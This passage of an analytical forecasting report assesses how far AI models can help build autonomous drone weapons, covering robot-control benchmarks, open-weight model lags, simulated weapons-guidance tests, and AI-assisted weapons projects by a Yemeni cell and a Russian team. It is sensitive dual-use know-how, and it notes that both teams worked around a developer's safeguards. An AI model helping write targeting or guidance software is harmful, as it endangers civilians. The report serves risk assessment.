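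| Chen and colleagues | 42 simulated tasks, after training for the benchmark | 6.9% |

The fall from 83% to 7% shows that a developer's own figure is a poor guide to how well a system will work in a stranger's workshop. It does not measure how much the maker exaggerated, because the tasks differ in difficulty. A1's success rate fell similarly, from 57% in its developers' main tests to 29% on a shared real-robot test and 0.02% in the RoboDojo simulation.

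The best model on RoboDojo's real robots had a success rate of 12.8%, while people steering the same arms by hand succeeded every time. In simulation, the best model reached 8.8% and people reached 76%. The human results show that the tasks were feasible, but the operators were experts with over a thousand hours of practice who had helped record the training data, so a newcomer would have done worse.

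Chen and colleagues also isolated the effect of unfamiliar surroundings by running the same simulated tasks in a standard scene and in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting and up to 25 pieces of clutter. They scored each model out of 100, with credit for partial completion. The overall leader's score fell from 22.0 to 1.6, and π0.5's from 20.9 to 5.8. Nearly every other model lost at least two-thirds of its score. Weapons have to work in places their builders did not choose, so this is the most relevant result for the forecast, even though it comes from table-top tasks.

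Rankings are less informative. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had testers at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes, run two models in turn without knowing which was which, and record the one they preferred. They ran 4,284 trials of seven public models. This method covers far more situations than a fixed set of tasks, but a preference shows which model is better without showing whether either is good. Atreya and colleagues thought gaming the rankings was less likely while the models were still weak. By June 2026, according to the former Meta researcher, some teams had volunteered as testers and then left many of their assigned tests unfinished, so the organisers were flagging models with few results.

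*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newest open model topped the RoboArena ranking in May, led another simulated benchmark in June with 39%, and beat all earlier models by clear margins on RoboLab, which Nvidia runs. But when the GPT-6 Astra group ran ten RoboLab tasks, Cosmos and π0.5 each succeeded in 18 of 50 trials. With so few trials, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so there could be a real difference between the two models, though a large one is unlikely.

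Even so, progress is fast. By September 2026, two months after the 8.8% result, the best public robot model had reached 19.3% on the RoboDojo simulation, and general-purpose models had overtaken the specialised ones. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports 22.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reports 35.7% for a system built on a vision-language model, rising to 47.2% after one demonstration.

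These gains don't translate directly into dangerous machines, for two reasons. First, better control of arms and grippers would add a lot to ground robots that must open doors or carry things, but it adds little to a flying drone, which already has an autopilot to move it. Second, running the model on a distant server can limit its use. Atreya and colleagues did this without noticeable delay in slow table-top work, but they expected faster tasks to need at least some computing on site. A drone also can't use a model on a distant server if an opponent jams its radio link.

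### Language models that write the joining software

Integrating components has long required skilled people, but language models can now do some of their work. Anyone can use a closed model through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this when people run the model on their own hardware. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long a new capability stays under some control.

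On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Epoch had measured a three-month lag in October 2025. Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions, which developers can train for deliberately or by accident, from those with private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in mid-2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

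| What the tests cover | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Hacking tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
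| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

The longer figures are probably the better guide here, because joining the parts of a robot is a new problem each time and so resembles a private test more than a published one. The lag may also be longer than four months by Epoch AI's own numbers. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 index points and estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the gap about seven months of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures are compatible if closed models have recently been improving faster than their longer trend.

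If developers keep releasing their weights and the lag stays between four and ten months, downloadable models will match today's best closed models between April and October 2027. AISI cautions that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

A builder only needs a model that is good enough for the job, and a model can be months behind the leading ones and still be good enough. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be for drone software, but open models are already doing difficult engineering in other fields. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI compared the open-weight GLM-5.2 with a closed model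 of similar skill on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and put the cost at about $6 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15 for the closed model.

### From a server to a gaming card

The largest open-weight models are free to download but hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, and a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A user would need more than 40 such cards or a rented server.

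In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models small enough to run on a single graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

A newer forecast suggests that the lag could be much longer for demanding work. In AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that a single gaming card will match the ability of GLM-5.2 in late 2027, and calls this conservative. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. On Osman's forecast, a capability takes about two years to get from the best closed model to a single card. Epoch's estimate rests largely on exam-style questions and user ratings, whereas AISI's includes long tasks with many steps, which are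 closer to integration work. It is reasonable to allow for a lag of six months to two years.

This lag matters mainly to people who need secrecy or lack a reliable internet connection, since others can rent a server. Such abilities will take even longer to reach a drone's onboard computer, because a gaming card draws several hundred watts.

### What openness changes

Righetti and Boulanin argue that openness lowers the barriers for everyone, including armies and armed groups, but that some releases lower them much more than others. A release lowers them more when the work is mature and takes little expertise to reuse. Someone working from a theoretical paper still has to do nearly all the engineering, whereas a tested and documented software package requires very little. The form of release also matters, since a public code repository reaches more people than an article behind a paywall.

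What an open design is for also matters. Someone could misuse a design for a surgical robot, but flight-control software is more likely to be misused and could do harm on a larger scale, because it makes a weapon mobile. Righetti and Boulanin expect open robot models to become more "misuse-ready" as the models learn to work with more kinds of robots and sensors, since each new use will take less engineering.

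Robot models are as open as the autopilot that Ukrainian manufacturers adopted, but much harder to reuse. The autopilot was a mature program with many users. When volunteers moved the robot model π0.5 into another open-source library, it failed every time until they corrected how the software prepared its images.

The benefits of openness are large and go mostly to people with no interest in weapons. Open software lets newcomers start without a big budget, lets researchers check one another's results, and speeds up the development of reliable machines. RoboArena's organisers offer free tests to researchers who have no robot. AISI points out that users of an open-weight language model can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Righetti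 and Boulanin think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging, and propose measures between fully open and fully closed.

Forecasters also benefit from open releases. Chen and colleagues could test 30 robot models largely because developers had released them. For closed systems, outsiders often have only the maker's videos. These rarely show the robot working in a new place, and Rivière and Denain describe them as mostly short and heavily edited. If every developer had kept its model private, the 83% for π0.5 might be the only figure available.

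The main counterargument is that a release is permanent. A developer can publish a withheld model later, but after publishing a model, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or recall the copies. This favours caution with the few releases that would remove a bottleneck, but it is a weak reason to restrict autopilots, which have been in circulation for two decades.

Finding those few releases is difficult because the method Righetti and Boulanin recommend assesses one piece of work at a time, while the danger of a release also depends on what is already available. Chen and colleagues published a framework that converts data formats and connects any of the 30 robot models to the same robots, which saves researchers weeks of tedious work. The framework doesn't make any individual model more capable, but where integration is the bottleneck, a well-documented tool like this could do more to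 bring about a working system than another year of progress in any one component.

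## How well do AI models build and control such systems in tests?

Several groups have measured integration directly by giving an AI model a robot or a simulated drone and a job to do with it. The models do best when they write software in advance for the machine to run. In September 2026, one model passed a test of finding and following a person with a small drone, which the best models had failed that summer. Models do worse when they steer a machine themselves from moment to moment, and even the strongest fail most of the harder weapons tasks. The evidence comes mostly from simulations and quiet indoor spaces, and an AI developer designed or ran much of the testing.

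### Connecting to an unfamiliar robot

In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight of its staff, none of whom knew much about robots, to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. It split them at random into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. This experiment directly measured how much AI helped people do the work, which Anthropic's later drone tests did not.

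Claude helped most with the first step, getting a laptop to exchange data with the robot and its sensors. There were many ways to do this, and much of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint, which probably narrowed the measured gap between the teams. Once connected, the team without Claude wrote its control program faster than the Claude team. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of which was a distraction. Its robot could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

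Two teams are too few to separate Claude's contribution from differences between the people. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so those who had to work without it that day were unusually disoriented. Anthropic expects Claude to make less difference for people who are less familiar with AI, who probably include many armed groups.

Within a year, Claude needed almost no human help with these tasks. In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up to the first experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat most of them alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the opening instruction and approved the model's commands. Both teams had completed four of the tasks in 2025, which took the team without AI 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 completed those four in under 10 minutes on average over three trials. Its predecessor Opus 4.1,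 working alone in August 2025, had got stuck connecting to the robot.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. A researcher with more robotics experience successfully programmed the whole task, so the hardware was capable of it.

These results matter for the forecast because integration involves connecting one product to another, which used to take skilled people hours. But the robot dog is a finished machine that can already walk, and taking control of it quickly is much easier than making a new machine work.

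A little human help may have made a large difference in 2025. In the same month that Opus 4.1 failed to connect to the robot dog, *Robot builds a robot’s brain* (2025) described a drone control system, flown on a real drone, for which an AI model had written every line of code "with minimal human input". The system handled mapping, flight data and mission planning, which are well-understood problems, and a successful demonstration leaves the number of failed attempts unknown.

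### Finding and following a person

Drone-Bench, the surveillance test Andon Labs developed in consultation with Anthropic, is harder because the drone has to interpret its surroundings. The software gets a photograph of a person's face and has to find that person again if they move out of view. The drone is a consumer model that costs about $100, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*.

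Andon Labs reproduced each of the five sub-tasks in software so it could test models many times without flying a drone. To set a standard for comparison, its staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, used coding agents to write a program for each sub-task. Together, the five programs flew the real drone successfully. A model passes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as the staff's. A specialist team could set a higher standard, and people working without AI would probably set a lower one.

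Anthropic reported results for 15 models from three developers, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every sub-task. The table gives the best results as of mid-2026.

| Sub-task | What the software has to do | Best result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn video of the office into a map of obstacles | About 47% of the baseline |
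| Localize | Work out where the drone is on the map | Passed |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and fly it | Passed |
| Detect | Find the person in the drone's video | Passed |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance | Passed |

Andon Labs tried programs from Fable 5, the strongest model, on the real drone. The programs detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline programs. But they could not get the drone from one room to another, and once flew it into a wall that the model had mistaken for a doorway. Fable 5 had passed the navigation sub-task in software, but navigation on the real drone depended on the faulty map, and errors accumulated from one step to the next.

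Andon Labs also ran each model ten times to see how consistent it was. At least one of Fable 5's runs reached the baseline on four of the sub-tasks, but its average score did so on only three. Across the models, average performance trailed best performance by about six months.

Counting only the best of ten runs can make a model look much more reliable than it is on a single run. If a single run succeeds one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the best run is often the relevant measure for a program written in advance, because someone can try ten versions, keep the one that works and copy it to every drone. The average matters more when a model steers live, because each flight is then a new run. The six-month gap therefore gives defenders less extra time than it seems to, at least against builders who can test their software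 properly.

### Why splitting the task gave warning

If Andon Labs had scored only complete flights, every model up to Fable 5 would have failed, and the first success would have looked like a sudden jump. Its scores for individual sub-tasks show steady progress on several of them, and by mid-2026 only the map was missing. Anthropic wrote at the time that end-to-end performance would "suddenly be within reach" once models could do the reconstruction.

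The warning in Anthropic's post soon proved correct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. By September 21 it had become the first model to pass the benchmark, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, for the French magazine *Le Grand Continent*. Anthropic's post refers to the second phase of Project Fetch, published on June 18, so the warning came at most slightly more than three months before a model passed.

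The new model's strengths match the sub-task that had held earlier models back. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a jump in spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had illustrated with three-dimensional models of a house and a car's transmission. Scores on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly questions had also been climbing quickly. These results don't establish what caused the improvement, but a forecaster who knew that spatial understanding was the bottleneck would have known which other tests to watch.

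Splitting a task into parts can show forecasters which part is missing, but not when it will arrive. A score of 47% does not mean that half the time has passed, and in mid-2026 a cautious forecaster could reasonably have allowed another year. The method also depends on having the right list of parts. If somebody finds a way to do the job without one of them, forecasters who are waiting for that part will get no warning.

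In a comment on *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, the LessWrong post that announced Drone-Bench, a reader objected that a person looking for someone in a building doesn't map it first, but walks in and looks. Andon Labs replied that it had considered having the model give the drone one instruction at a time, such as to go forward three metres, but the drone then moved too slowly to follow anyone, and the models were "really bad" at it. That was a good answer for the models of the time, but it may not hold for later ones, since general-purpose models rapidly got better at steering robots in the autumn of 2026.

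None of the 15 models was open-weight, so the original results are little direct evidence of what a group could do with a downloaded model. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra after the lag of four to ten months seen on other tests, one will pass Drone-Bench between January and July 2027. The closest evidence on open models comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, which used a different kind of test, in which models steered a drone directly. Small open models navigated well but often failed to follow the required procedure or to stop at the right point.

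*DroneBench*, a separate benchmark with almost the same name as Andon Labs' benchmark, has four tasks that involve building a drone control system from scratch. In one, the model has to work out how to control a system without being given a description of it. Recent models score above 50%, but these results are not comparable with Andon Labs' figures.

### Weapons software in simulation

Following a person slowly through an office falls far short of attacking one. In September 2026 Anthropic published three simulated tests of whether models can write flight software for weapons. A model received a written brief, a simulated small drone and a fixed number of trial flights. It wrote a program, tested it in flight, and used the results to revise it before the next flight.

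The first test was of terminal guidance, and the drone had to hit a vehicle that someone had already selected. In the second, it had to find a target somewhere ahead and release a load close to it. The third tested whether the drone could fly a route as its satellite signal became unreliable. The table compares Claude Opus 5, which did best overall, with the open-weight Kimi K3.

| Test | Conditions | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
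|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a chosen vehicle | Parked, easy to see | 80% | 15% |
| | Moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| | Average of all nine settings | 20% | 1.6% |
| Releasing a load within five metres | Still, marked target | Nearly always | 83% |
| | Target moving slowly | 76% | 53% |
| | Weaving target, gusting wind | 28% | Almost never |
| Flying a route | Satellite signal intact | Within a metre or two | Reached the destination |
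| | Signal lost near the end | Within five metres on about a third of flights | Over 100 metres off |

Anthropic's other models mostly fell between these two. Against the parked vehicle, Mythos Preview succeeded on 70% of launches and Mythos 5 on 53%, but the smaller Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 5%, worse than Kimi K3. When the vehicle blended into its surroundings, Opus 5 was the only model to score any hits, at 8%. No model could consistently handle vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

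The averages across the nine settings depend on how many hard settings Anthropic chose to include. Opus 5 hit the vehicle on about 108 of 540 launches, but 48 of those hits came in the easiest setting, as did nearly all of Kimi K3's few hits. The results for individual settings are more useful, but each comes from only five trials of twelve launches. Launches within a trial are not independent, because the model keeps reworking the same program, so the 60 launches provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would.

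The scoring also underestimates the finished software. A model's strike rate includes its early launches, when it was still finding its mistakes, so its last program, which is the one a builder would use, could be considerably better than the average.

How far open-weight models trail closed models depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3 had less than a fifth of Opus 5's success rate against the parked vehicle, but it was not far behind at releasing a load over a still target, and it succeeded in more than half of its flights against a slowly moving one. This is the strongest result in the tests for a model that anyone can download. Armed groups already drop loads on targets from piloted drones, which limits the added danger.

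Interfering with the satellite signal worked much better against the weaker models. When the signal disappeared, the strongest models detected the loss and stopped relying on it, but Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept relying on it. A signal that drifted slowly from the true position misled every model, and none succeeded in the hardest setting. Existing defences that disrupt navigation would therefore still stop much of what these models wrote in September, though a drone that stays within sight of its target depends less on satellites.

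Anthropic calls its results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without internet access, ready-made programs or anyone to review the flight data. Real builders have all three, and Anthropic thinks a human partner could have corrected many of the weaker models' mistakes.

That is convincing for the software, because the tests had models write nearly everything themselves, whereas a group assembling commodity components would start from software that already works. The group could therefore do better with Kimi K3 than Kimi K3 did alone. But 80% isn't a minimum for a physical weapon. In the first test, a person had chosen the target and the drone was already flying a few hundred metres from it. Nobody had to build the drone or get it there, and no part could break. The tests also cover different stages of a mission and don't show whether one model could combine them into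 a working system.

### When the model does the steering

A model that controls a machine directly has to keep up with it, whereas one that writes a program can take minutes to think. With direct control, the results are also much more sensitive to the equipment around the model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a range of models controlled simulated robots, a robot arm and a real robot dog. When the models set the movements of a simulated arm themselves, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and several completed none.

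Small additions made a large difference. When Mythos Preview could place a pointer on the camera image to learn what was there and how far away it was, its success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Most other visual aids, including a map of distances laid over the picture, barely helped. The models seem to have struggled more with judging position reliably than with a lack of information.

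Adding a good component could also make a system worse. Berman and colleagues paired language models with a specialised robot model that proposed each movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. This worked far better than having the language models control the robot directly. On familiar tasks, though, every pair did worse than the robot model alone, because the language model kept overriding sound proposals. On three new tasks that the robot model could never complete by itself, pairs with the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. A forecast based on the scores of the separate parts could therefore be too high or too low.

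The language models that Berman and colleagues tested were too slow to balance a legged robot in real time. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce one every few seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The simulator was therefore paused while each model decided what to do. On the real robot dog, no model completed one loop of an office corridor. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door.

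By November the results looked much better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had models control a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. The firm then scored it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

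GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It never got all the laundry into the washing machine, and no model tested ended an attempt with even one item inside. On the other five tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts. Loading a dishwasher was among the tasks with the worst results, and all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.

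The walking result bears most on a dangerous machine, since every model reached the goal every time. In July, Berman and colleagues found that no model could make the same type of humanoid stand up from the floor. Their main finding was that scores depend on how the model connects to the robot, and choosing where a robot should walk is a much easier task than moving each joint. The difference between the two results therefore can't be treated as four months of progress without the same connection in both tests.

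Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives better evidence of a trend because it combines many benchmarks in one index. In November, Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top two, above every specialised robot model. Playground measures progress by the odds that the leading system outscores a 2024 model on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. But on real robots, the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one leading test. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use.

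Playground also found that, until recently, a language model's coding ability was a good predictor of its skill with robots. The current top models do much better with robots than their coding scores predict, even after adjusting for general ability. Playground suggests that laboratories may have started training models specifically for robots, though it says public results cannot settle the question. In June, Ilie and colleagues had attributed Claude's improvement to general progress rather than any concerted work on robotics. If laboratories are now training models for robotics, robot skills could improve faster than general progress would suggest, and forecasters would need to track them separately.

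### Simulation, slow flight and developers' own tests

Anthropic has a reason to publish reassuring results because it sells the models, and a reason to publish alarming ones because it argues for tighter chip controls and more research into open-weight safety. These incentives are less likely to bias the Drone-Bench results, since Andon Labs ran the tests and kept the benchmark from Anthropic, and the first model to pass came from a competitor. The weapons tests are more exposed to bias because Anthropic designed and ran them itself, and four of the five models were its own. The gap those tests found between open and closed models therefore rests on one open-weight model and one company's set-up. Having an outside group test several open-weight models would be more useful than measuring Opus 5's score more precisely.

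Simulation is better at ranking models than at predicting how often a real machine would work. Every model in the weapons tests flew the same randomised scenarios, so the comparison between them is fair, but the absolute success rates could be too high or too low. Anthropic's simulated scenery was simpler than the real world, which made objects easier to recognise, but the simulated drone's camera was worse than many that real drones carry. In two small comparisons with real machines, neither involving a weapon, the main weaknesses matched those in simulation. Fable 5 failed on the real drone at the step the software had identified, and the real robot dog made many of the same mistakes as the simulated one.

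Tests that only ask a model written questions are an even worse guide, especially to how safely it behaves. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when they controlled the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this rate does not indicate how often a robot would do this in a real home.

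In the indoor drone test, Drone-Bench, Andon Labs also flew only slowly, in one office layout with few people, and did not test flight in crowds or outdoors. At higher speeds, the software has less time to correct errors and the image blurs. The test conditions are very different from a battlefield, but closer to those of an attack on an ordinary building, where nobody is jamming signals or shooting at drones. The result should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate for attacks on civilians more than for use in war.

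Jamming matters most for designs in which a large model flies the drone, including the systems at the top of Playground's index. According to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, this is why armies will probably combine large remote models with smaller ones on the drone. A program that a model wrote before take-off does not need the link, but it can handle only situations its builders foresaw and tested, so an unfamiliar building or a change in the weather may make it fail.

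## Has anyone outside a state programme built such a system?

Neither of the two closest cases, the Yemeni rocket cell and the Russian drone team in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, produced a working autonomous weapon. Armies have gone further. Ukrainian investigators say a Russian drone that could pick its own target killed three civilians in July 2026, although some of their evidence is equally consistent with a simpler machine.

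### The rocket cell in northern Yemen

The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic reports a field test of only the rocket. The rocket is also the most relevant to the forecast, because its flight computer was a commodity component about as powerful as a phone. Rocket motors are not commodity components, so the rocket was only partly a commodity system.

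Claude took the place of human software engineers. The cell ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to review it and another to do research. With them, the cell fitted an open-source autopilot to the flight computer, wrote control software and simulated flights. But Anthropic says that the people in its weapons cases already had access to their hardware and expertise with it. The Yemeni case is therefore evidence that AI can supply skills that a team of engineers lacks, but it is little evidence of what beginners could do.

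Anthropic inferred from the cell's later questions to Claude that the test had failed. It has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but it saw little of the programme beyond the work done with Claude. Rockets can fail for many reasons unrelated to software, so the failure doesn't show that the code was bad. The ban may not have ended the work, since the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

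The rocket would not have been an autonomous weapon even if the test had gone perfectly. It was meant to have terminal guidance, but Anthropic describes no software for choosing the target, so the case is mainly evidence about integration.

Journalists went further than Anthropic in identifying the people behind the accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* takes it as clear from the context that they were Houthis. El Deeb (2026), in the Associated Press story *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, more cautiously says only that the location suggests this. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons, saying its forces had their own modern production capabilities.

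Al-Assad's denial, as El Deeb reports it, is a weak argument about motive. A movement that can already make missiles may still be short of software engineers, and a Houthi official has an obvious interest in presenting his side as self-sufficient. But location alone does not tie the cell to the Houthi leadership, because a group of engineers working on its own initiative could have been in the same place.

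### The Russian drone team

The Russian design came much closer to an autonomous weapon, since the drones were to choose their own targets. The software was also supposed to locate enemy drone pilots. The team trained its vision model on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and told the software to spare Russian equipment. For demonstrations, the team repeatedly used the same point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target.

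The team started the project, which it called DronDoc or Serafim, in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity up to August, so a few people reached simulations and real circuit boards in at most three and a half months. Gormley thought a terrorist group would need two years or more, but that estimate was for a machine that flies, and Anthropic reports no flight.

Anthropic rated the maturity of the team's systems by Technology Readiness Level, a scale that runs from level 1, where researchers have only observed a basic principle, to level 9, where a finished system has been proven in use. By the usual definitions, components that work together in a laboratory are at level 4, and a prototype that works in realistic conditions is at level 6. On that reading, the swarm as a whole was at about level 4, and a working demonstration would need at least level 6. Most of the work between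 those levels is integration. A swarm that shares information perfectly in simulation can still fail in the air, where cameras shake and radio contact drops out.

Anthropic knew a lot about the code, because Claude wrote and tested it and saved it in the team's files, but it knew much less about the people and their workshop. It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work, and found ties to a regional university with a federal research centre. If the team had flown a drone without mentioning it to Claude, Anthropic would probably not have known.

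Both teams worked around the company's controls, which blocked many but not all of the Yemeni cell's requests. Neither used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, so the two cases don't show what the same people could have achieved with those models. Both cases also come from the records of one company, which published only its most notable cases. People who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would not appear in those records, so two is the minimum number of serious attempts.

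### What armies leave to software

The armies in Ukraine have automated the end of a drone's flight on a large scale. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, says Russia first used machine vision in drones in mid or late 2023, with the Lancet. It judged in June 2025 that such drones still could not tell targets apart by themselves and relied on people to do so. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone.

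Terminal guidance is fairly easy to verify, because the operator who chose the target can describe what the drone did next. Swarms cause more confusion. Ukrainian units have flown small groups of drones whose software decides which one attacks first and when. An operator still sets the target, so these are not autonomous weapons, even though they sound more advanced than a single drone that picks its own target.

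There are fewer reports of drones that do choose targets, and the evidence for them varies. *Ukraine's Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* relies on a Ukrainian drone developer, who announced that AI-controlled drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight during a test in 2024. The test would have taken place at least five months before the Institute for the Study of War wrote that vision-equipped drones could not distinguish targets. Both accounts could be right, because the developer described a single test and the Institute described drones in general use. But a developer benefits from being seen as first, and an announcement is weaker evidence than a wreck or a flight record.

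Ukraine's government has been open about its interest in such systems. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Kramer (2026) interviewed Mykhailo Fedorov, the recently dismissed defence minister, who expects the country's drone and robot strategy to continue without him. Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August.

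In September, a NATO-backed Swedish drone picked a target and bombed it, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar. The drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. How much such a map leaves to the software depends on the area it covers. If the map confines the drone to a field with one vehicle in it, the person has in effect chosen the target, but if it covers a town, the software decides almost everything.

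### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, according to the Norwegian news agency NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian military officials and investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others, and told The New York Times that Russia was letting AI choose the final target. The independent Russian news outlet Meduza summarised their evidence in detail in *NYT* (2026).

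As the investigators understand it, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. When it gets close, its software looks for a kind of object it has been trained to recognise, and attacks one. Because the software selects the specific object to attack, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, though only narrowly.

The findings that Meduza lists do not all carry the same weight.

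| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering at the end | The drones may have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and a small onboard computer | The drone could use images in flight | It may have used them only to stay on course |
| Unencrypted code that showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise | The software could pick an object for itself | Whether it did so on this flight |
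| Similar wrecks from other attacks, some from before July 6 | The design was not a one-off | Whether every drone ran the same software |

The code is the most important finding, because the other findings would also fit a drone that only flew to a point on a map. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other wrecked drones, but the article did not show the wreck of the one that killed the three people. The officials who interpreted the code belong to one side in the war. Their account is detailed and probably right about what the drone could do.

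It is less certain what the drone did that day. It hit a wall before it reached the petrol station, so its software may never have selected a target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports for the news site Semafor that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. That can be true even if the software never selected a target. The drone also killed people without working as its builders intended, and an armed group's unreliable system might do the same.

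The Russian state ran this attack, so it does not count towards the forecast, but the onboard computer is still relevant. According to Meduza, the computer was an Nvidia product that costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but resellers do. An armed group with access to the same resellers could get the computing hardware without a state's laboratories, but it would still have to write working software or find someone who has.

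### Why wreckage and video rarely prove autonomy

An older dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya remains unresolved. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before, when Turkish-backed forces of the internationally recognised government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator.

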